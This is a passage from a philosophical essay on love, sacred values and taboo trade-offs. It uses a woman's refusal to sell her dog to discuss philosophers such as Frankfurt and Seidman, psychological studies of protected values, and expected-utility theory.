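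Anderson's barrier excludes a method of choosing, but people can still choose. A daughter may let down a friend to nurse her mother without ranking the two. The barrier would no longer hold if the comparison turned out to be useful, and Chang thinks every comparison is useful in some situation. For example, the judge of a youth art contest may have to decide whether a piece of doggerel has more artistic merit than some subway graffiti, a question that would seem silly elsewhere. Anderson also assumes that comparing two goods means putting them on a common scale and maximizing something, but people can rank oatmeal above cereal without any such scale. Anderson could be right about how we decide between a mother and a friend and still be wrong that they are incomparable.

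Bernard Williams made a narrower point about deliberation in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976). A man can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Some moral philosophers would have him reason that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams said that this gives him "one thought too many", and that his wife might have hoped that the thought that she is his wife would be enough, without his also asking whether a principle allows him to prefer her. Williams took the case from Charles Fried, who had excluded rescuers with an official position, such as a ship's captain. A captain might need the extra thought, because he has duties to the other passengers.

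The criticism of the husband also applies to Ana, although nobody offers him a trade. If she calculated whether the breeder's offer exceeded Rex's value, we would wonder how much she cared about him, even if she concluded that he was worth more. The criticism concerns how she should think and leaves open whether she has a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on value pluralism distinguishes a criterion of right action from a procedure for making decisions. A consequentialist may hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences and still advise people not to calculate consequences, because they often do worse when they try. Ana, like Ben with his umbrella, may choose in line with a ranking without consulting it.

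Harry Frankfurt located the barrier in the will. He imagined a mother who thinks carefully about giving up her child for adoption, concludes that it would be best, and decides to do it. When the moment comes, she can't, though she hasn't found a new argument or changed her mind about the old ones. Frankfurt called this "volitional necessity". It differs from an addict's compulsion because she doesn't want to be free of it and wouldn't want to be someone who could give the child away. Her deliberation excluded nothing, since she considered the option and even chose it before finding that she couldn't carry it out.

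The mother can't remove the barrier by deciding to. It gives way only if her love changes or conflicts with something else she can't betray. Frankfurt's example of such a conflict is Agamemnon, who had to sacrifice either his daughter or the army he commanded, and who betrayed part of himself either way. Frankfurt also argued that without necessities of this kind our decisions would be arbitrary. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* disputes this and argues that people can care about things autonomously without such necessities. It does seem too strong to require that everyone who cares be unable to act otherwise. A man with heavy debts might be able to sell his dog, be tempted to every day, and still keep it out of love.

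An act can also be unthinkable when it doesn't involve a loved one. *Responsibility Regarding the Unthinkable* (Zimmerman 1995) begins with Connie, who rushes to help a child bleeding from the head in the street while other pedestrians walk past. If walking past is unthinkable for her, that may be because she would help any injured child. So even if Ana can't bring herself to sell Rex, that alone doesn't show that she is attached to him in particular.

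Seidman (2008), in *Caring and the Boundary-Driven Structure of Practical Deliberation*, gives the most detailed account of when a barrier holds and when it gives way. He claims that if we care about something, we are disposed to rule out actions we believe are incompatible with it. Suppose a man cares about the survival of Tibetan culture but thinks he can do nothing for it, and so has no plans involving it. While looking for work, he finds a job with a public relations firm that defends Chinese policy in Tibet. Normally he would not even consider it. If he had no tendency at all to rule it out, Seidman says, we would conclude that he didn't care about Tibet.

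The more deeply someone cares about something, the stronger a reason they need to reconsider acting on that concern. Seidman plans to take one highway to San Francisco, and news of congestion would make him reconsider. He would reconsider going to a talk he cares about only for a stronger reason, such as a last chance to collect the tickets for a family holiday. Even losing a holiday he had looked forward to would not make him reconsider repaying his brother.

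His main example is Irene, a recently widowed teacher who can no longer afford to live near her children's good school. She first looks for solutions that fit everything else she cares about. A friend tells her that teachers can afford houses in Iowa City, but she immediately rules out moving there because her ailing mother lives near her current home. She also rules out a well-paid job in management consulting, which she would find meaningless. When no teaching job will do, she becomes willing to leave the classroom and looks for a post as an assistant principal. When that fails too, she still rejects consulting and searches harder for meaningful work, eventually finding a job with a charitable foundation. If that search had failed, she would have had to ask whether meaningful work mattered more than her children's school, and she doesn't know how she would have answered.

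Irene considers only the options compatible with all her relevant concerns. She considers going against one of those concerns only when she is convinced that no compatible option will work, and she starts with the one she holds least deeply. There may be some she would never go against. The same account fits Ana. She could dismiss the breeder's offer without a thought and still have to ask whether to accept it if her brother needed an operation and she had tried everything else. We would think less of her attachment if she had thought of selling Rex before she thought of selling the car, even if she ended up doing the same thing.

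Seidman says that if someone had no disposition to exclude such options, that would be conclusive evidence that they don't care. The disposition can be overridden, so Frankfurt's mother may still care about her child even though she considers adoption in the end. Seidman doesn't infer that her child and the alternatives are incomparable. If reason requires us to maximize a single value, he thinks excluding options is a useful shortcut for people with limited time and attention. If there is no single value to maximize, he thinks it is part of what makes deliberation reasonable, because it narrows a problem that might otherwise have no definite answer.

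### Driving to the cinema

Loving parents drive their children to the cinema, knowing that children die in car crashes. They buy an ordinary car when a safer one is available, and spend the difference on a holiday. If caring about a child required never trading her safety for a treat, these parents would not count as caring about their children.

Parents take such risks partly because the child likes films and a childhood without any avoidable risk would be miserable. But parents also take children along on errands that benefit only the parents. Staying at home has its own dangers too, so parents have no choice without risk.

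Raz could say that driving is an indirect exchange, which doesn't symbolise any lack of regard for the child. But incomparability fits the parents' behaviour badly. They go to the cinema on a dry evening and stay at home when the roads are icy, but they would drive on ice to reach a hospital. They respond to both the size of the risk and what they would gain by taking it, as we would expect if they were comparing the two. Raz could reply that he meant only that the child herself is incomparable with money, not small risks to her. He would then need to explain how the risk of losing her can be comparable with a film when she is not.

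Anderson can plausibly say that parents owe a child reasonable care, not perfect safety. But how much care is reasonable depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what the parents would have to give up to prevent it. Deciding what parents owe therefore requires some of the weighing that Anderson wanted to avoid.

On Williams's account, a father who decided that a film was worth a one-in-ten-million chance of losing his daughter would have one thought too many. But a father who never thought about danger would be careless, since checking the seat belts and the weather is part of looking after her. The thought too many must therefore be about her worth rather than the risks to her. The mother in Frankfurt's example may be unable to give up her child but still able to drive her across town, and she can't work out how fast to drive from her inability to give the child up.

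Seidman's principle excludes only what people believe to be incompatible with something they care about. Driving a child to the cinema is compatible with her safety because she will almost certainly arrive unharmed, but a drive with an even chance of killing her would not be. Somewhere in between, the risk becomes too great, and the limit depends on the purpose, since parents will accept a risk for a heart operation that they would never accept for a film. Seidman's boundaries can move, but only after a search for alternatives has failed, and parents don't exhaust the alternatives before driving to the cinema. His account works best when the loss is certain or very likely. Ordinary risks seem to fall inside the boundaries, so something else has to settle whether to take them.

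All of these philosophers therefore need to distinguish accepting an offer to exchange the child from acting in a way that implies a rate of exchange. An economist could work out an implied price from the parents' choice of car, but the parents have never agreed to give her up for that price.

Parents can refuse to sell their child to a billionaire and still drive to the cinema without hypocrisy, even though the drive puts her at risk. The billionaire is paying for them to lose her, so there is no deal if she stays. The trip to the cinema doesn't depend on losing her. If she comes home safely, the evening has gone exactly as they planned.

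But it doesn't matter much whether the exchange is direct. Agreeing to lose a child, or running a serious risk of it for a trivial reason, counts against a parent whether or not anyone has made an offer. Suppose a stranger testing a traffic camera offers the parents $50 to drive their daughter round the block, which is no more dangerous than the trip to the cinema. Accepting wouldn't show that they didn't love her. But we would doubt the love of a father who moved abroad for a slightly higher salary and never saw his daughter again, even though he had accepted no offer for her. Raz already concedes the general point when he remarks that some balances show disloyalty.

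The distinction also doesn't excuse parents from weighing risks. Suppose they have $400 to spend on their daughter's safety. One device would lower her chance of dying by one in a million, and a better car seat at the same price would lower it by a hundred in a million. Parents who thought it improper to look at such figures might buy the device and leave her less safe. Choosing between the two only requires comparing one risk with another. Deciding to spend $400 rather than $4,000 requires comparing her safety with the other things the family wants, and they can't avoid that decision, because spending nothing is also a choice.

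Similarly, Ana lets Rex off the lead in a park near a road because he enjoys it, accepting a small chance of losing him for an ordinary pleasure. It doesn't follow that she would give him up for enough ordinary pleasures, or for the money to buy them.

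## What people do when offered a trade for something sacred

Ana is imaginary, so her refusal only shows what we expect of someone who cares about her dog. Psychologists and economists have put similar offers to real people, though usually for a forest, a holy city or a principle. They call a value "sacred" or "protected" if the person who holds it says no benefit would justify giving it up. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues compare two slightly different definitions. Philip Tetlock and his co-authors define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important. Baron and Spranca define protected values as those that resist trade-offs, particularly with economic values. Under Baron and Spranca's definition, Rex could be protected for Ana even if everyone else in her village would willingly sell a dog.

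### Why some offers cause outrage

People resist some comparisons because they are unfamiliar or difficult. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) argue that people resist others because they think making them would be shameful. Following Raz, they hold that people who put a price on a friendship, a child or their loyalty to a country seem to disqualify themselves as friends, parents or citizens. They write that "To compare is to destroy". Fiske and Tetlock are describing what people believe about such comparisons, which may be false, so Chang's objections to Raz don't count against their claim.

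A routine trade-off is between two ordinary goods, such as money and a car, or money and a gardener's work. A taboo trade-off is between a sacred value and an ordinary good. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) expected American liberals and conservatives to agree that babies, body organs and the basic rights of citizens are not for sale. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred values, for instance when a hospital has one liver and two dying children who need it.

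Which trades are taboo depends on the culture. According to Fiske's theory, people organise their relationships in four ways. A family may share its food without keeping accounts (communal sharing), soldiers obey their officers (authority ranking), friends take turns buying the drinks (equality matching), and a greengrocer charges by the kilo (market pricing). People usually find trade-offs within one of these arrangements easy, but they have no higher rule for trade-offs between them. Fiske and Tetlock say that people usually react worst when someone brings market pricing into a communal relationship. Most people would think a greengrocer kind if he gave free apples to a hungry customer, although he would also be mixing communal sharing with market pricing.

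The theory makes sense of the misunderstanding between Ana and the breeder. He sells puppies for a living, so putting a price on a dog is routine for him, while Ana treats Rex as one of the family. The theory is less useful for predicting offence, because we often learn which model governs a relationship by seeing which offers offend people. Fiske and Tetlock accept that cultures, rather than the four models themselves, determine where each model applies, sometimes ambiguously. They based their claims about outrage partly on pilot data.

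Tetlock and colleagues later tested these reactions in experiments. They expected outrage to include harsh judgements of a person's character, anger or contempt, and a wish to see the person punished. They also expected people who had merely considered a taboo trade to feel tainted and to reaffirm their values afterwards, a response they called "moral cleansing".

In two experiments, one of them with political activists, Tetlock and colleagues found that people responded with outrage and moral cleansing when someone put a money value on something sacred. In the other experiment, 228 participants each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who managed health care at a major hospital, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, according to Overcoming Bias' *Automatic Norms*, a blog post on the study. Saving Johnny conflicted with another sacred value in the tragic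 versions, and with something that wasn't sacred in the taboo versions.

They also predicted that the longer observers believed a decision-maker had considered betraying a sacred value, the angrier they would be, even if he did the right thing in the end. This resembles Williams's complaint about one thought too many. If a man took a week to decide whether to sell his daughter, people would be troubled even if he refused. Long deliberation looks better when the choice is tragic. If two children needed the same liver, most of us would think more of an administrator who agonised over the choice than of one who made it quickly.

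The participants were judging someone else, Robert, and gave up nothing by condemning him. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that people's actual choices may contradict what their community declares sacred.

Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. The new description may include a fact they had overlooked. Money that a hospital doesn't spend on Johnny may pay for other patients' treatment, in which case the choice was always between lives. To rule out the same complication, Chang excluded money for her mother's operation from the billionaire's offer. But a new description can also add no information, as when an official calls a budget cut "a painful choice between competing duties" without naming any of the duties. If people then accept the cut, their earlier refusal depended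 more on the label than on what they stood to lose. We can't tell from acceptance alone whether people learned something or just responded to the label.

### How absolute is "never"?

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) suspected that people often say "never" without looking for exceptions, much as someone might agree that all apples are red. They interviewed 50 students about 13 situations, such as cutting down every tree in an old-growth forest. On average, the students called 57 percent of the situations unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The share of students who gave this answer ranged from 28 percent for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins to 90 percent for a company dumping its rubbish in a river.

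The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would make each of these acceptable. They could do so for about half of their protected answers, but they changed only about a tenth of the protected answers.

An online version with 46 participants offered a wider choice of answers, and the share of protected items was again 57 percent. Participants gave up the protection 40 percent of the time when they thought of a counterexample, and 5 percent of the time when they couldn't. But the overall share fell only to 54 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The drop was small partly because some items that nobody had challenged became protected.

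Counterexamples had a larger effect in another experiment. Among participants who considered counterexamples for half of the items, the share of those items they treated as protected fell from 48 to 34 percent, while the share for the other items hardly changed. Even this drop may exaggerate the effect of reflection, because participants who have to think of objections to their answer and then get the same question again may guess what the researchers want.

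Unreflective overstatement therefore explains some protected values, but apparently not most. Few participants were using "never" as shorthand for something subtler, either. Baron and Leshner let them say that exceptions were imaginable but never happened, or that exceptions happened but people couldn't recognise them reliably. Participants chose one of these options for only 13.5 percent of items, and for 38 percent they said they couldn't imagine any acceptable case.

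Protected values can also conflict with each other. In another questionnaire, participants imagined they were the US president and had to choose between cuts to two programmes, such as famine relief and the enforcement of civil rights laws. When participants held protected values about both programmes, they usually didn't think it would be immoral to cut either one to save the other. But in 23 percent of these cases they said that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12 percent when they held no protected values about either programme. Some people may keep two absolute values by assuming they will never have to choose between them.

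People's responses to risk give a better reason to doubt that they would never trade away a value, even when they say so. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible benefits included halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and the possible harms ranged from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several species. Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected if a participant said that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or that it was unacceptable even then. The table shows how often participants approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

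| Chance of the harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

If losing a species were infinitely worse than going without the wheat, even a one-in-ten-million chance of losing it should be unacceptable, because a tiny fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite. Baron and Leshner add that a government that repeatedly takes a 10 percent chance of losing a species will almost certainly lose some.

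Participants may have treated one in ten million as zero. But in a further experiment, the number of harms mattered as well as their probability. People were more willing to risk the death of one dolphin than the deaths of 125, and Baron and Leshner found no significant difference in this effect between protected and unprotected values. Only 29 participants had values of both kinds, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

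Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". This seems right about people who claim that some outcome is infinitely bad, but it applies less clearly to people who are following a rule about what to do. Baron and Leshner themselves think protected values are often such rules. They mention that people who protect forests say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would make no difference to any forest. Someone with a rule against destroying forests can consistently accept a remote risk of a forest fire, just as parents who would never sell their daughter can drive her to the cinema despite the small risk of a crash.

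People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. Earlier studies had found that people who protect forests tend to say that destroying a small one is as bad as destroying a large one. Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin reported in 2007 that this insensitivity to quantity depended on how they asked people about their preferences. Bartels (2008) found something similar with decisions to cause harm. Participants' approval depended partly on which moral rules they endorsed when they judged a single decision, but on the total harm when they judged two options side by side. Ana might likewise answer the breeder differently when she considers his offer alone than when she sees it next to her brother's hospital bill, and it would be hard to say which answer reflected her real preference.

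### Are they holding out for a better offer?

Someone who says "never" may be bargaining. Baron and Leshner note that negotiators often make false claims of this kind, and Ana might be hoping the breeder will raise his offer. If so, more money should make her less hostile.

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this among people with a great deal at stake. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed compromise on the issues in the survey. The researchers classed 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and around 80 percent of the refugees as absolutists, meaning that they rejected compromise however great the benefit to their people.

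The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one survey, the basic version required Israel to give up 99 percent of Judea and Samaria, the settlers' name for the West Bank, without taking in any Palestinian refugees. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, instead of the money, the Palestinians made a symbolic concession by giving up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. This had little practical value to the settlers, since the basic deal already kept the refugees out.

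Participants who weren't absolutists reacted as bargainers would, becoming less angry and less supportive of violent opposition to the deal when a benefit was added. Absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence. This also happened in versions that promised a life of peace and prosperity instead of money.

The symbolic concession cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among the absolutist students by about half, and the odds of intense support for violence among the absolutist settlers by three-quarters. Participants didn't seem to think the concession made the deal more likely to succeed, so they probably weren't treating it as a sign that peace would follow.

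These reactions are hard to explain as bargaining, but Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, not whether people would accept the deal. Someone can find an offer of money insulting and still take it. The researchers assigned the deals at random, so they can show that the benefits angered absolutists. They can't show that sacred values explain why absolutists reacted differently from other people, because they didn't assign those values at random and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

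Adding money may also change what people think they would be agreeing to. Giving up land for peace is a painful compromise, but accepting a payment as well can make it look like a sale. The cash the breeder added may have made his offer seem worse to Ana for the same reason.

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) asked 43 adults to choose one statement from each of 62 opposite pairs, such as "You are a dog person" and "You are a cat person". Some pairs were about belief in God or willingness to kill an innocent person. The researchers then held an auction in which participants could sell their answers for real money by signing a document that stated the opposite.

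For each answer, a participant could name the lowest price she would accept, from $1 to $100. She then rolled two ten-sided dice to set an offer in that range, and if the offer was higher than her price, she sold the answer at the offered amount. Asking for more than her true minimum would not raise the offer and might lose her a sale she wanted. She could also refuse to name any price, and Berns and colleagues classified the answers that people refused to sell as sacred.

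Participants offered to sell an average of 59 percent of their answers. Most responses were either the minimum price of $1 or a refusal to sell. The researchers repeated the questions 6 to 14 months later with 28 of the 32 people whose brains they had scanned. These participants gave the same answer for 96 percent of their sacred items. They gave right and wrong as the reason for 73 percent of their sacred choices, compared with 28 percent of the choices they had been willing to sell.

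Some participants may have refused only because $100 was too little. Each sale actually earned them less than that, because the researchers paid each participant the average across all the items, sold and unsold. If that average covered all 62 items, selling one more answer for $100 would have raised the payment by only about $1.60.

Berns and colleagues acknowledge that the amounts were low, but argue that fewer and fewer people named prices as the prices approached $100, so a higher limit would not have bought many more answers. This extrapolates from people who named a price to people who didn't, and those who refused could include both people who would have signed for $10,000 and people who would never sign.

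Participants were also selling only a signature. Someone who signed a statement that she was willing to kill an innocent person would still be free not to kill anyone. Berns and colleagues reasonably treat a refusal to sign as evidence of integrity, but we can learn little from it about what people would accept to give up the valued thing itself.

The researchers scanned participants' brains while they read the statements, before they knew about the auction. Statements that participants later refused to sell produced more activity in two areas on the left side of the brain, the temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Other studies had linked these areas to moral judgement and to remembering rules. Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules, without calculating costs and benefits. Even if they are right about how people reach these choices,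 a utility function could still fit the choices, just as Ben can choose in line with his utilities by looking out of the window.

Other imaging studies have looked at willingness to fight and die for sacred values. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, warns that the two most direct ones used people selected for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to other people. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, a study of supporters of an Al Qaeda associate, researchers told participants that their peers were less willing to fight and die than they were. The participants' own willingness then fell, and the researchers found no sign that it fell less for sacred values than for others, even though the feedback outraged participants more when the value was sacred.

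Bargaining therefore seems to explain few of these refusals, and people reconsider some sacred values for reasons other than money. This fits Seidman's account of deliberation fairly well. Someone may dismiss a cash offer at once but think again when another deep concern is at stake. But his account doesn't explain why a larger offer should make people angrier.

### Duty and consequences

People who refuse a trade may care about the consequences of accepting it, their duty to refuse, or both. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, devised a test that uses gifts to charity to detect a mixture of the two motives.

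Suppose you have 20 francs and write down how much you want to give to a charity. You seal your decision in an envelope. With probability p, someone opens the envelope and carries out your decision. Otherwise someone shreds it unread, and the charity receives a fixed amount k whatever you wrote. If you care only about outcomes, your expected utility from giving d francs is:

EU(d) = p × u(20 − d, d) + (1 − p) × u(20 − k, k)

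The first number in each bracket is what you keep, and the second is what the charity gets. Your decision d appears only in the part multiplied by p. Making p smaller shrinks that part but doesn't change which d makes it largest, so you should give the same amount at every probability above zero. Chen and Schonger prove this without assuming expected-utility theory. They assume only that your ranking is complete and consistent, and that you prefer a lottery that shifts probability towards outcomes you rank higher.

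Someone who puts duty first and uses outcomes only to break ties will also give the same amount at every probability. Her duty doesn't depend on whether anyone opens the envelope. If several gifts would satisfy it, she chooses among them as someone who cared only about outcomes would.

A person with mixed motives may behave differently. Suppose she values each franc she keeps at 1, and values deciding to give d francs at 4 × √d, whether or not anyone carries out the decision. If someone is certain to open the envelope, giving 4 francs is worth 16 + 8 = 24 to her and giving 16 is worth 4 + 16 = 20, so she prefers to give 4. If the chance is one half, giving 4 is worth 8 + 8 = 16 and giving 16 is worth 2 + 16 = 18. These totals leave out what she keeps if someone shreds the envelope, which is the same for both choices. She now prefers to give 16, because giving costs her less on average but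 deciding to give is worth as much to her as before.

Chen and Schonger ran the envelope test in Zurich with 264 people, who could give to Doctors Without Borders. The chance that someone would open the envelope was either 15 in 16 or 3 in 16. Average gifts rose from 25 percent of the money at the higher chance to 38 percent at the lower one. But the researchers had shredded most of the decisions, so the result is based on the 71 envelopes they opened. In their main regression, the effect was significant only at the 10 percent level.

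Chen and Schonger also ran an online experiment in which 902 people divided 50 cents with the Red Cross. As the chance that a decision would be carried out fell from 100 percent to 1 percent, the average gift rose from 18 to 27 percent of the money. Their regression estimates a difference of about 7 percentage points between decisions that were certain to be carried out and those that had no chance of being carried out, which was significant at the 5 percent level. They describe this as a 33 percent increase because it is roughly a third of the average gift of 23 percent. The researchers could see every online decision, however, so some participants may have wanted to look generous.

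Chen and Schonger tested two other explanations. Some participants might have wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average. If so, when their decision was unlikely to count, they would have given more if the charity otherwise got nothing, but less if it otherwise got all the money. Participants gave more in both conditions. They might also have put less thought into decisions that were unlikely to count. But in the laboratory they took about as long to decide at either probability, and online they didn't spend more time when their decision was certain to count.

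The pleasure of thinking oneself generous is harder to rule out as a motive. A person who writes down a large gift can enjoy that feeling even if a shredder destroys the paper. Chen and Schonger distinguish self-image from duty in theory, but either could make people give more as the chance of having to pay falls.

We also can't tell from the theorem whether Ana is following a duty. If she would refuse to sell Rex at every probability, her behaviour would be the same whether she cared only about keeping him or only about her duty to him. The results also don't show that people with a sense of duty lack a utility function. The person in the example above maximizes expected utility, but her utility depends on what she decides as well as on who gets the money.

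The findings are a reason to be careful with surveys. If Ana refuses partly because she wants to be the kind of owner who wouldn't sell, she may refuse more readily on a questionnaire than when the breeder has the money in his hand. The participants in Baron and Leshner's studies and in the peace surveys were answering hypothetical questions. In the auction run by Berns and colleagues, people sold their answers more often than they had said they would accept money when asked hypothetically. But the hypothetical questions were about giving up a belief or habit for life, while people in the auction only had to give a signature.

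### From causes to loved ones

Fiske and Tetlock mention friends and children, but none of these experiments offered people a trade for someone they loved. Participants were mostly defending principles and causes, which often concern a kind of thing rather than a particular one.

People with protected values often accept like-for-like trades. When Baron and Leshner asked for counterexamples, participants mostly said they would sacrifice some lives to save more lives, or some species to save more species. In one of their questions, a logging company offers to exchange 1,000 square miles of old-growth forest for 100 square miles of similar forest in a national park. Someone who wants as much ancient forest as possible to survive has a good reason to accept, even if she would never cut down a forest for money.

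Ana refuses a like-for-like trade when she turns down the duplicate, and she would probably refuse two duplicates. The results for forests and species therefore don't show that she would accept a bigger or better substitute. Hood and Bloom's copying-machine experiment is closer to her case, although it tested whether children would accept a copy, not what price they would take.

The peace surveys are also closer to Ana's case in one respect, because Jerusalem is a particular city. Another city, equally beautiful, would presumably not satisfy the people who hold it sacred. But they share their attachment with a community that has fought over the city, and they may be angry on its behalf, whereas Ana's neighbours don't feel betrayed when someone sells a dog.

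Money would plausibly anger Ana as it angered the absolutists, since friends are indignant at such offers too. The symbolic concessions are less likely to sway her. The absolutists softened when their opponents also gave up something sacred, but Ana would be no more willing to hand over Rex if the breeder offered to give up a dog he loved. They have no dispute that a fair exchange of sacrifices could settle.

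The findings about risk seem to apply more directly. People who said they would allow no harm to a species still accepted a small enough chance of harm if the benefit was large enough. Loving parents do the same with their children, but this doesn't show whether they would accept any sum for the certain loss of a child.

Researchers could not ethically make real offers for people's children, but they could make them for wedding rings or childhood toys, raising the price until the owner agreed or the money ran out. An owner who sold her ring would have shown that it had a cash price, though she might still grieve for it. If she refused every offer, she might have no price, or one higher than the researchers could afford.

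## How a utility function tells individuals apart and prices them

Expected-utility theory can describe an owner who has a price and an owner who has none. It can also easily represent Ana's wanting Rex himself and not just a dog like him, because the outcome can include which dog is in her doorway. Cohen's complaint that a maximizer treats valuable things as containers for value wrongly suggests that the theory can't make this distinction, which it needs to describe Ana well.

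### The swap test

Compare two outcomes. In one, Rex sleeps across Ana's doorway and the duplicate lives contentedly with the breeder. In the other, the dogs have changed places. They are fungible for Ana if

u(Rex at home, duplicate at the breeder's) = u(duplicate at home, Rex at the breeder's)

More generally, two individuals are fungible for an agent if her utility stays the same whenever they swap places in an outcome. Two ordinary banknotes in the shopkeeper's till are fungible for her, but the banknote she has framed isn't fungible with either of them. Frankfurt's benefactor, who doesn't mind which poor people he helps, might have a utility function that just counts how many he helps. The count stays the same if one poor person takes another's place, so poor people are fungible for him, even though he helps them for their own sakes.

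The test can mislead us if something else changes along with the swap. If Rex would pine at the breeder's and the duplicate wouldn't, Ana might oppose the swap because she wants every dog to be happy, so Rex has to be content in both outcomes. The duplicate's better hips don't cause the same problem, because they would make Ana welcome the swap if she cared only about a dog's qualities.

Suppose her utility is 100 with Rex, 40 with the duplicate, and 20 with no dog, and each $1,000 adds 1 in each case. The swap would lower her utility by 60, so she isn't indifferent to it, and her cash price for it is $60,000. If the breeder took Rex and left her with no dog, she would want $80,000. At exactly $60,000 she is indifferent between keeping Rex and taking the duplicate with the money, but the dogs still fail the test because she would not be indifferent to the swap without the money.

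We could find numbers like these by offering Ana gambles between her best and worst options until we found one she considered exactly as good as the middle option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces this method to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Ana would be indifferent between having the duplicate for certain and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of keeping Rex and a three-in-four chance of having no dog, since 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40. The duplicate is therefore a quarter of the way up from no dog to Rex. As with Ben's umbrella, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so we can't compare her numbers with his. Even if Ben also gave Rex 100 and no dog 20, he might miss Rex more or less than she would.

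### Rex, or the dog who shared her past

An outcome can identify the dog in the doorway by name, as Rex, or by description, as the dog who shared Ana's past. The choice makes no difference to the breeder's offer, because the duplicate is neither Rex nor the dog who shared Ana's past.

The two can differ if Ana is wrong about the past. Suppose the puppy she named Rex lived with her for four years, and then a kennel sent the wrong dog home and she never noticed. The wrong dog has lived with her for the six years since, and the first is now on a farm. A function defined by that puppy's identity assigns the 100 to the dog on the farm, while one defined by the longest shared past assigns it to the dog in the doorway.

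The two utility functions can also rank whole lives differently. Ana nearly took Rex's brother home from the litter, and might have grown just as fond of him. If her utility function names Rex, she now ranks that life below her actual one. If it refers to whichever dog shared her past, she may rank the two lives equally.

If Ana had raised Rex and his sister together, both dogs would fit the description, and a function that mentioned only a shared past would treat them as fungible. Few people feel that way about two dogs they have raised, let alone two children. Ana could add detail, such as which dog was with her on the night her father died, or she could use their names.

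Expected-utility theory works with either way of writing the outcomes, so it doesn't settle whether love depends on history or on the individual as such. According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, the theory can't describe the reasons for anyone's preferences. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a more general framework in which preferences depend on the properties that the agent sees in each option. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) reports a similar idea from Philip Pettit, who thinks that our preferences really depend on properties. If Pettit is right, Ana's utility function doesn't fully explain her preferences until we know which of Rex's properties she cares about, and "being Rex" would be an odd property.

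### The four axioms

We can't assign numbers like Ana's to just any set of preferences. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit the expected value of some utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, she ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she ranks C at least as high as A.
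- Independence: if she ranks B at least as high as A, she also ranks a lottery with some chance of B at least as high as one with the same chance of A, provided that the rest of the two lotteries is identical.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

The theorem also says that the function is unique except for its zero and its unit.

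Completeness requires Ana to be able to rank Rex against the cash. How demanding this is depends on what "prefer" means. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) adopts a definition common among economists, on which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A over B, though he notes that it needs repair to allow for indifference. On this definition completeness is nearly automatic, because Ana must either sell Rex or keep him. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, so on their view Ana could choose without having a preference. Many of them deny that rationality requires complete preferences. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists ask only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules.

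People can also prefer things that aren't good for them. Broome brushes his teeth thoroughly, so by the economists' definition he prefers thorough brushing, but his dentist has hinted that this is wearing his teeth out. Likewise, Ana's 100 for Rex doesn't imply that she is better off with him than with a younger dog.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose Ana preferred a spaniel to Rex, the duplicate to the spaniel, and Rex to the duplicate. She would trade Rex for the spaniel and the spaniel for the duplicate, then pay a small sum to get Rex back. She would end up where she started but with less money, and someone could repeat the trades. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends all the axioms with arguments of this kind, which assume that people will trade for what they prefer. Ana might refuse to trade dogs under any circumstances, but then whether she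 has traded one matters to her, and the description of each outcome should include it.

Under the independence axiom, her preference between two lotteries should not depend on what they have in common. If she prefers Rex to the duplicate, she should also prefer a 10 percent chance of Rex to a 10 percent chance of the duplicate when the other 90 percent has the same outcome in both lotteries.

### What continuity commits Ana to

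Continuity seems to be the axiom most at odds with caring. It implies that for any gain, however small, Ana would accept some chance of losing Rex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who say they wouldn't accept any chance of death for $10. Yet they would probably go back across a road for a dropped $10 bill, at a small risk of being run over.

Suppose Ana and Rex are out for a walk and she sees a $10 bill on the other side of the road. If they cross, there is a probability p that a car kills Rex, and in that case she never picks up the money. Otherwise she has Rex and $10, worth 100.01. Crossing is exactly as good as staying where she is when

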